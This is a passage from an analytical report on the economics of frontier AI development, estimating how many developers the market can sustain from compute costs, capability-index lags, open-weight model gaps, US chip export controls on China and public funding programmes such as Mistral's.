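Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company then raised another $107.3 billion in November through its public share sale and a concurrent private sale. This reserve of roughly $240 billion would pay for those five contracts for a little over two years, even without any revenue.

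Lenders also fund Anthropic's computing through loans that do not appear as its own borrowing. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip company Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may deliver capacity late, or not at all, if such loans become unavailable.

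AI developers and their suppliers depend on many of the same investors and lenders, so they could all lose funding at once. After the Nasdaq 100 share index fell by 6.4 per cent on 5 November, some investors valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion, down from as much as $2 trillion a month earlier. Anthropic's share sale still set a record, which suggests that the leading developers could raise money even when investors are nervous, but it is weaker evidence that a developer in fifth place could.

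Under Amodei's forecasts, costs could far exceed revenue for a time. He told Patel that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and might build about 100 gigawatts in 2028, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The capacity built in 2028 would then cost at least $1 trillion a year. Yet in the slowest case he considers plausible, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions in 2028 and reaches trillions by 2030.

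For that reason he expects careful developers to order less computing. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Such caution helps keep costs in line with revenue, but a developer with richer backers can take the larger risk.

### How many firms the figures allow

The square-root formula for free entry can be used to estimate the number of firms from these costs and the size of the market. One estimate cited earlier puts the generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year. For a market of that size, the number of firms depends mainly on what counts as the cost of staying at the frontier.

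| Cost of staying at the frontier | Per year | Firms in a $200 billion market | Firms in a $400 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, from Goldstein and Salib | $1 billion | 14 | 20 |
| Anthropic's research computing in early 2026 | $12 billion | 4 | 5 |
| All Anthropic's research, staff and other remaining costs | $23 billion | 2 | 4 |
| Two-thirds of Anthropic's five largest computing contracts | $69 billion | 1 | 2 |

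The last row assumes that Anthropic will keep using about two-thirds of its computing for research. That row probably gives too few firms, because customers should be spending more by the time the computers arrive. The first row gives too many, because one training run is a small part of the cost. The other two rows suggest two to five firms, which fits both the airliner and cloud forecasts.

Small differences between the growth of costs and the growth of spending soon change how many firms a market can support. If each firm's cost tripled every year while customers' spending only doubled, a market that could support four firms would support two after three years. If spending also tripled, it would still support four.

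The formula also assumes that competition reduces margins, to 25 per cent with four firms. But Anthropic kept 66 per cent of its revenue after serving customers and paying for partners and marketing, close to the 67 per cent in Amodei's illustration of a profitable developer. If every developer could keep that share, a $200 billion market could support five firms with yearly costs of $23 billion each, instead of the two given by the formula. That margin may not last, because Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, and a shortage keeps prices up. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them further.

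The leaders also set the cost of staying at the frontier, because a developer with more revenue can spend more on its next model, and its rivals must then spend more to match it. A healthy cost ratio at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that smaller rivals can keep up. If matching the leaders costs $23 billion a year, a developer with $5 billion left after serving its customers would need another $18 billion from other sources every year. Google and Meta can take that much from their advertising businesses, but an independent company would have to keep raising it from investors.

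### Developers that left and developers that entered

Several companies have stopped training their own large models since 2023, and others have reached the frontier or come close to it.

| Developer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Gave up the race in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff |
| Adept | Gave up its own general-purpose models in June 2024, when Amazon hired its founders |
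| Character.AI | Stopped training its own large models after Google rehired its founders in August 2024 |
| xAI | Started in 2023 and soon reached the front; SpaceX bought it in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Started in 2023 and came close to the front with V3 in December 2024 |
| Meta | Fell behind in 2025 and returned to the front in October 2026 |

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but a year later a frontier data centre cost $5 billion to $7 billion. Adept and Character.AI were never quite at the frontier. Adept specialised in models that could operate a computer, but general-purpose models could soon do that too. Adept's fate supports Chow's doubt that a speciality can protect a developer from larger competitors.

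None of the biggest spenders has stopped training frontier models. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* listed five developers with enough computing for frontier training in June 2025: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It rated only Google and OpenAI as certain to have enough in 2026, partly because xAI would have to raise $30 billion to $35 billion. All five were still training frontier models in late 2026, and xAI's new owner had raised $86 billion by selling shares in June 2026.

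So far, rising costs have kept newcomers out more than they have driven out established developers. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in 2025, about a twentieth of what a frontier data centre cost a year later. The post suggests that even a major discovery might not be enough for the company, because rivals with more computing power could learn of it and use it first.

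A large developer could also leave the frontier gradually. SpaceX already rents computers to Anthropic for $15 billion a year, so if SpaceX's own models fell too far behind, it could rent out more of its data centres and spend less on training.

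## Whether followers can stay within months of the leader

A developer with enough money can still fall behind. If AI is like space launch, where rivals took ten years to land a booster, one developer could keep a lead for years. If followers can cheaply match each new model, as Goldstein and Salib argue, leads should last only months. Most lags measured so far are between about four and eight months, which is much closer to the second case. But a lag of that length can keep a follower out of the leading group, because the leader has usually moved ahead again by the time the follower catches up.

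### Who has held the record

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from over 50 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is, so it can place early and recent models on one scale. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

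Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so old models' scores can change slightly. Developers may also publish only their best results, or tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't stop tuning.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the record between then and June 2026. These models held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made all 17.

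A company can stay ahead much longer than any one of its models, though. OpenAI held the record for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Judging by the scores, it also held the record from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Most changes at the top in those ten months were one OpenAI model replacing another.

The margins were often too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score has an uncertainty range of at least 11 points. Recalculating the index can also change who led. Gemini 3.1 Pro had held the record for two weeks that winter according to the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, but had never held it according to Epoch AI's later scores.

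### A changing leader and a changing group

For a forecast of the number of leaders, whether a fourth company can join the top three matters more than which of the three is ahead this month. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to mid-June 2026. The last column gives the time from when any model first reached a score to when each developer's best model did.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Lag at release |
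|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 161.0 | 1.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 155.1 | 0.5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.4 | 5 months |
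| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.7 | 8.5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta (April 2026) | 148.9 | 8 to 10 months |

Three developers were within two months of the record, six were within about six months, and nine were within about ten.

No other company joined the top three by setting a record in more than three years, but the followers' distance from the leader varied. xAI's Grok 4 was only three months behind when it came out in July 2025, but xAI had fallen much further behind by April 2026. Meta was four months behind that April and, according to Patience, back at the front in October.

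The lags are rough estimates, because a small difference in score can move the matching date by months. In November 2025 the record jumped by about three points in one day. Z.ai's models of April and June 2026 both scored within that jump, so both match the same date. Z.ai's lag therefore seems to have grown from under five months to seven, even though its second model was better.

Measuring a follower's lag on release day also leaves out the wait for its next release. As of mid-June 2026, the record had been above Google's best score for more than four months.

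### Closer ratings, different strengths

Users see a more crowded field than the list of record holders suggests. On the website LM Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points below another should still win about 36 per cent of their contests.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks these ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53 per cent, the gap to the twentieth by 61 per cent and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 per cent. This is only partly because companies released more models, since the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

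Developers tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A developer that trailed its best rival by 10 more points in a category such as coding or mathematics tended to gain 4.8 more points there with its next release. Raman and colleagues offer a model in which this happens because returns diminish, so a developer that is behind gains more from the same investment than one already near the top.

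The models still had different strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. This fits Amodei's expectation that differences between models will protect some of their makers' profits.

Use on OpenRouter also became less concentrated among developers. The equivalent number of developers, weighted by the amount of text their models processed, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, although OpenRouter's data doesn't cover most people who use AI. Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition for leaderboard places caused any of these changes.

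Close ratings are weak evidence that models are equally capable. A voter may not be able to tell which of two long proofs is correct, or which of two programs will fail next month. Ratings could therefore converge even if one model could do much harder work than another.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Outsiders can test open-weight models more freely than any others, so their lag behind the leader is the best documented. Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months.

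That method favours the follower. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted a match if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the trials. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points fits the six-month figure better, because the record has been rising by about 15 points a year and would take a little over six months to rise by 8.

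Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. Leading developers also don't always release their most capable models, so outsiders can compare followers only with the leaders' released models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate of the lag by giving models 70 short tasks in hacking and related skills, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a leading closed model released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

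AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because its tests included fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated network also had no staff or software defending it. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

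The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across several fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier, close to the 8.5 months in the table above. The shortest recent estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page that uses an index by the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains two newer results.

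| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
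| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several | about 7 months |
| Tests in several fields, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

It is unclear whether followers are catching up. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities for models released between January and September 2025, and its later results show a shorter lag. But Epoch AI found that the average lag on its general index was three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

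A short lag also doesn't make a follower a close substitute. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score, but by then the best closed model scored 60. A customer choosing a model that day would compare those two scores and might not care how recently 51 had been the record.

### Whether computing or methods decide the lag

If followers trail mainly because they have less computing power, only companies that can buy as much of it as the leaders will catch up. If secret methods matter more, a well-funded follower could still stay behind.

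Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes. They collected scores and training details for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × log₁₀(training computing) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

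The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The period effect reflects improvements in methods across the industry, and the developer effect reflects what one company does better than others with the same computing. The remainder is specific to a single model.

They estimated b at 0.79, so ten times the computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Across all 809 models, computing explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance and developer effects explained 14 per cent. Nearly half of the variation was particular to individual models.

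Computing mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest part of their data, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the latest part. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without superior access to computing.

Better methods helped more below the frontier than at it. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the industry cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a low score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and shared progress and companies' own methods contributed about equally. A follower can therefore match an old level with relatively little computing power but still needs an enormous amount to set a record.

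The finding about the frontier is weaker than its percentages suggest because it depends on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues compare them across a nearly 5,000-fold rise in computing. But GPT-4 was already out when Llama 2 70B was released, and it scores about 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used for GPT-4, the rise to GPT-4.5 would be only about 190-fold. The study also relies on outsiders' guesses of the computing used for several closed models, although leaving those models out gave similar results.

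It gives little evidence on whether today's leaders have secret methods, because the estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that each could be zero. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much computing these models use while answering. When they added ten of them, computing accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

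Later models suggest that computing power alone doesn't decide who leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher. Epoch AI calls both estimates speculative, but they would have to be far off for GPT-5 to have used more than Grok 4.

DeepSeek's progress also seems too fast for shared methods to explain. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with about a seventh as much computing as GPT-5 and reached almost the same score 8.5 months later. At the pace of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, making up for a sevenfold gap in computing would have taken more than a year and a half. DeepSeek may have had better methods of its own or learned from other companies' models through distillation.

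### Whether AI-assisted research could lengthen leads

All these measurements date from when people still directed AI research. A leader whose AI did much of the research could progress faster than its followers, and the lag in months would at first understate how much the gap had grown.

Suppose the leader and a follower both improve by 15 points a year, and the follower is 7.5 points, or six months, behind. The leader then speeds up to 22.5 points a year while the follower stays at 15. After a year the gap has doubled to 15 points, but the lag has grown only from six months to eight, because the leader now gains 15 points in eight months rather than a year.

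Progress has already sped up once without producing such a lead. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Several companies adopted those methods within months, and no model since has led for as long as GPT-4 did when progress was slower.

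If AI research were speeding itself up, the pace of progress should keep rising. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record score on the index rose at about 16 points a year by Epoch AI's later scores and about 13 by the scores it published in May. Both rates are close to the earlier 15, so the index shows no sign of a self-sustaining acceleration up to that point. However, an acceleration that had only just begun would be hard to detect over such a short period, and equal steps on the index may not represent equal amounts of research.

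Even if AI does speed up research, followers may benefit too. A follower can pay to use a rival's released coding model in its own research, and may have a similar model itself. If a leader reported that AI now did half of its research work, that would show a change in its methods, but not a growing lead, unless rivals reported lower figures measured in the same way.

The cyber results offer an early test of whether a sudden advance can lengthen a lead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, but warned that this estimate could not be used to predict whether they would match those jumps. In October, Epoch AI still placed the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which puts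 it level with the leading models of April at the latest. If open-weight models were still below the level of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in February 2027, their lag would be at least ten months.

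## Whether governments will restrict or pay for additional developers

The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that governments will keep the number of AI leaders down, while the comparisons with airliners and supercomputers suggest that they will pay for developers that would otherwise drop out. By early December 2026, the United States had slowed several Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, but no government had forced a frontier developer to stop. Governments outside the United States and China had paid for some developers, but none of these had reached the frontier.

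### Two countries with many developers

Akimitsu calculates the HHI for both developers and their countries. In his sample of frontier models, the country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The developer index stayed near 500, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares.

The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. An index of 5,539 is possible only if 16 of them came from one country, 6 from a second and 1 from a third. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 4,930. The counts for 2025, the last full year, give an index of about 4,100. Concentration has therefore risen since 2023, but probably by less than the 2026 figure suggests.

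The country count helps show which governments could control the frontier. In 2025, companies and institutes in the United States and China released nine out of ten models in the sample, so an agreement between those two governments could cover those models. But the count doesn't show why the models come from those countries, since investors and engineers could have produced the same pattern without any government restriction. It also doesn't show how many leaders each country has.

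The count also doesn't show where developers train their models. Some Chinese companies rent computers in Malaysia or Indonesia, which gives the United States a way to restrict them outside China.

### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through foreign affiliates, and many began renting computers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

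American policy has sometimes loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips, and officials now judge each application separately. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China then in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers.

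The United States tightened its rules again in November, after a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia chips. Data centres outside China now need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100s, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). OpenAI had more than two thousand times that much at the end of 2025.

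The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China got nearly a quarter of its AI computing from rented computers abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. If the computing needed to reach a given quality halves every eight months, a developer that lost a quarter of its computing would reach that quality about three months later. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise the delay to about seven months.

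Chinese developers were already around six months behind, so losing only the rented computers would put them about nine months behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible lag. The calculation assumes that developers can't replace the lost computing power, although some are already looking for replacements in Europe.

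Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the effect on the two countries' total computing. The ratios below compare the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands quickly | 2030, if it expands slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
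| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy lies between these two. Under strict enforcement, the ratio in 2030 depends mainly on how many chips China can make.

### Which Chinese developers are most exposed

The new rule threatens small developers more than large ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have income from other businesses, are first in line for the best Chinese chips, and are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Even so, Tencent's president said its model training would slow. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are not profitable and must keep releasing new models to attract investors.

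Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next major model might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may not do so until at least early 2027.

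Government policy only partly explains these delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at stopping other companies from training on their models' answers. Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its latest model owed its performance to this method.

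Four Chinese developers were within about ten months of the record in June, but only Alibaba has a large profitable business to support its models. Export controls could therefore reduce the number of Chinese developers near the front even if the best of them stays close behind American developers.

DeepSeek is testing whether a developer can manage without American chips. It has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The article puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Only about a fifth of the AI memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable. But the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors by 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

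After four years, the controls have not pushed any Chinese developer out of the group close behind the leaders. They may have helped keep Chinese developers out of first place, although those developers might have trailed anyway. The November rule is the hardest test so far, and its effect on new models will not be clear until 2027.

### The agreements of September 2026

Neither of the two September 2026 agreements limited who could develop frontier AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced on 29 September, asks companies to monitor their models, check that their controls work, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive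 attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it could continue to train models. It also does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

A few days earlier, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the governments to notify each other of serious accidents but not to agree on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share.

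This requires much less of governments than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day the new chip rule took effect. The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The two governments are therefore discussing AI safety while one of them tries to slow the other's developers.

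The United States has acted more forcefully against one of its own leading AI developers. In summer 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The temporary order limited who could use Anthropic's models but did not stop the company from training new ones.

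### Whether safety rules and pauses favour existing leaders

A safety rule can reduce the number of developers if it costs every company a similar amount. If audits and reports cost each developer $100 million a year, the rule would add less than half a per cent to the roughly $23 billion a year that Anthropic was spending to stay at the frontier in early 2026. The same $100 million would be a tenth of the revenue of a company that takes in $1 billion a year, though matching the $23 billion in spending would still be a larger obstacle for that company.

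Existing leaders could gain more from writing the rules. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government might later put into law. The signatories include all five American developers that usually appear on lists of leaders, so those developers could propose tests that suit their own methods. There is no evidence yet that they have done so. The accord is also voluntary, so a new developer doesn't need their approval.

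A pause by the top developers could increase the number of leaders. If they stopped improving their models for three months while everyone else continued, a follower six months behind would end up only three months behind. Amodei recognises this problem in his proposal to slow development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

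A larger American lead over China would allow a longer pause, which gives supporters of a pause a reason to support chip controls. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, they may keep tightening controls on China without ever slowing American companies.

The effect of an international pause on the number of leaders would depend on its terms. If governments capped capability, followers could catch up to the cap and the leading group would grow. If they instead allowed only existing projects to continue, no newcomer could join. Neither the accord nor the US–China dialogue includes either kind of limit.

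### Public money outside the United States and China

Several other governments have paid for AI development, but most have spent far less than the leading companies. The table shows how long each programme's budget would cover Anthropic's yearly costs of $23 billion.

| Programme | Budget | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates: Falcon Foundation | $300 million | 5 days |
| South Korea: national AI models | 530 billion won (about $390 million) | 6 days |
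| Canada: computing strategy | C$2 billion over five years (about $1.4 billion) | 3 weeks |

The United Arab Emirates had the most early success. In September 2023 a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which led a popular ranking of open-weight models. The next year the institute committed $300 million to the Falcon Foundation to support open AI projects. But its models did not keep up with the best American and Chinese ones.

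South Korea chose five teams to support in August 2025 and asked them to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to review them regularly and drop the weakest until two remained, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. A government that pays for AI may also reduce the number of developers it supports, because a small budget split among five teams leaves each with too little computing power.

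Canada is spending most of its AI funding on computing. It promised the AI company Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new data centre. Cohere sells models to businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model overall.

The European Commission has proposed a much larger investment, a €20 billion fund for four or five very large data centres. That is about $23 billion, or one year of Anthropic's costs. But the plan relies partly on private money, and many organisations would share the computers.

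None of these programmes has produced a leader. In June 2026, all nine developers within about ten months of the record were American or Chinese. So far the programmes resemble small national supercomputer projects more than Airbus, though they may still succeed at other things, such as training researchers or making models that work well in Korean.

### Mistral and the comparison with Airbus

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best candidate for an AI equivalent of Airbus. It develops open-weight models and presents itself as Europe's alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion). Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet* reports that Mistral calls this the largest share sale by a European technology company.

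Only part of that money is public. The South Korean company Samsung led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which combines European Union money with private investment. ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд* reports that Luxembourg and Belfius, a Belgian state-owned bank, also invested. Reports of the round don't list how much each investor paid, so the public share is unclear. Even if it were half, it would be only about $1.7 billion.

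Private companies have been important backers of Mistral from the start. The chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for an 11 per cent stake. Mistral has also borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris. These investors and lenders expect a return, whereas the governments behind Airbus accepted much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly.

Mistral also has little money for a developer trying to lead. Its September funding round would cover about eight weeks of Anthropic's costs. PitchBook, a financial data company cited by ServerNews, estimated in June that Mistral had raised about $4 billion and OpenAI $186 billion. Mistral expects its annualised revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by October.

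Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the new money would give Mistral about as much computing power as Chinese developers have, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. He said this before the November rule, which could leave his Chinese rivals with less. Mistral can still buy Nvidia chips, and it competes with those rivals for customers who want open-weight models, so American restrictions on China may help it as much as European public money does.

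The American order to Anthropic may also have helped Mistral by showing European governments that they could lose access to foreign models. Their contracts could then support Mistral as NASA's supported SpaceX. But these governments mainly want control over their data and reliable access, which a developer can offer without having the best model.

From 1992, launch aid could cover up to a third of the cost of developing an Airbus model. To cover a third of the costs of a developer that spends as much as Anthropic, European governments would have to provide about $7.7 billion a year, more than twice what Mistral raised in its September funding round.
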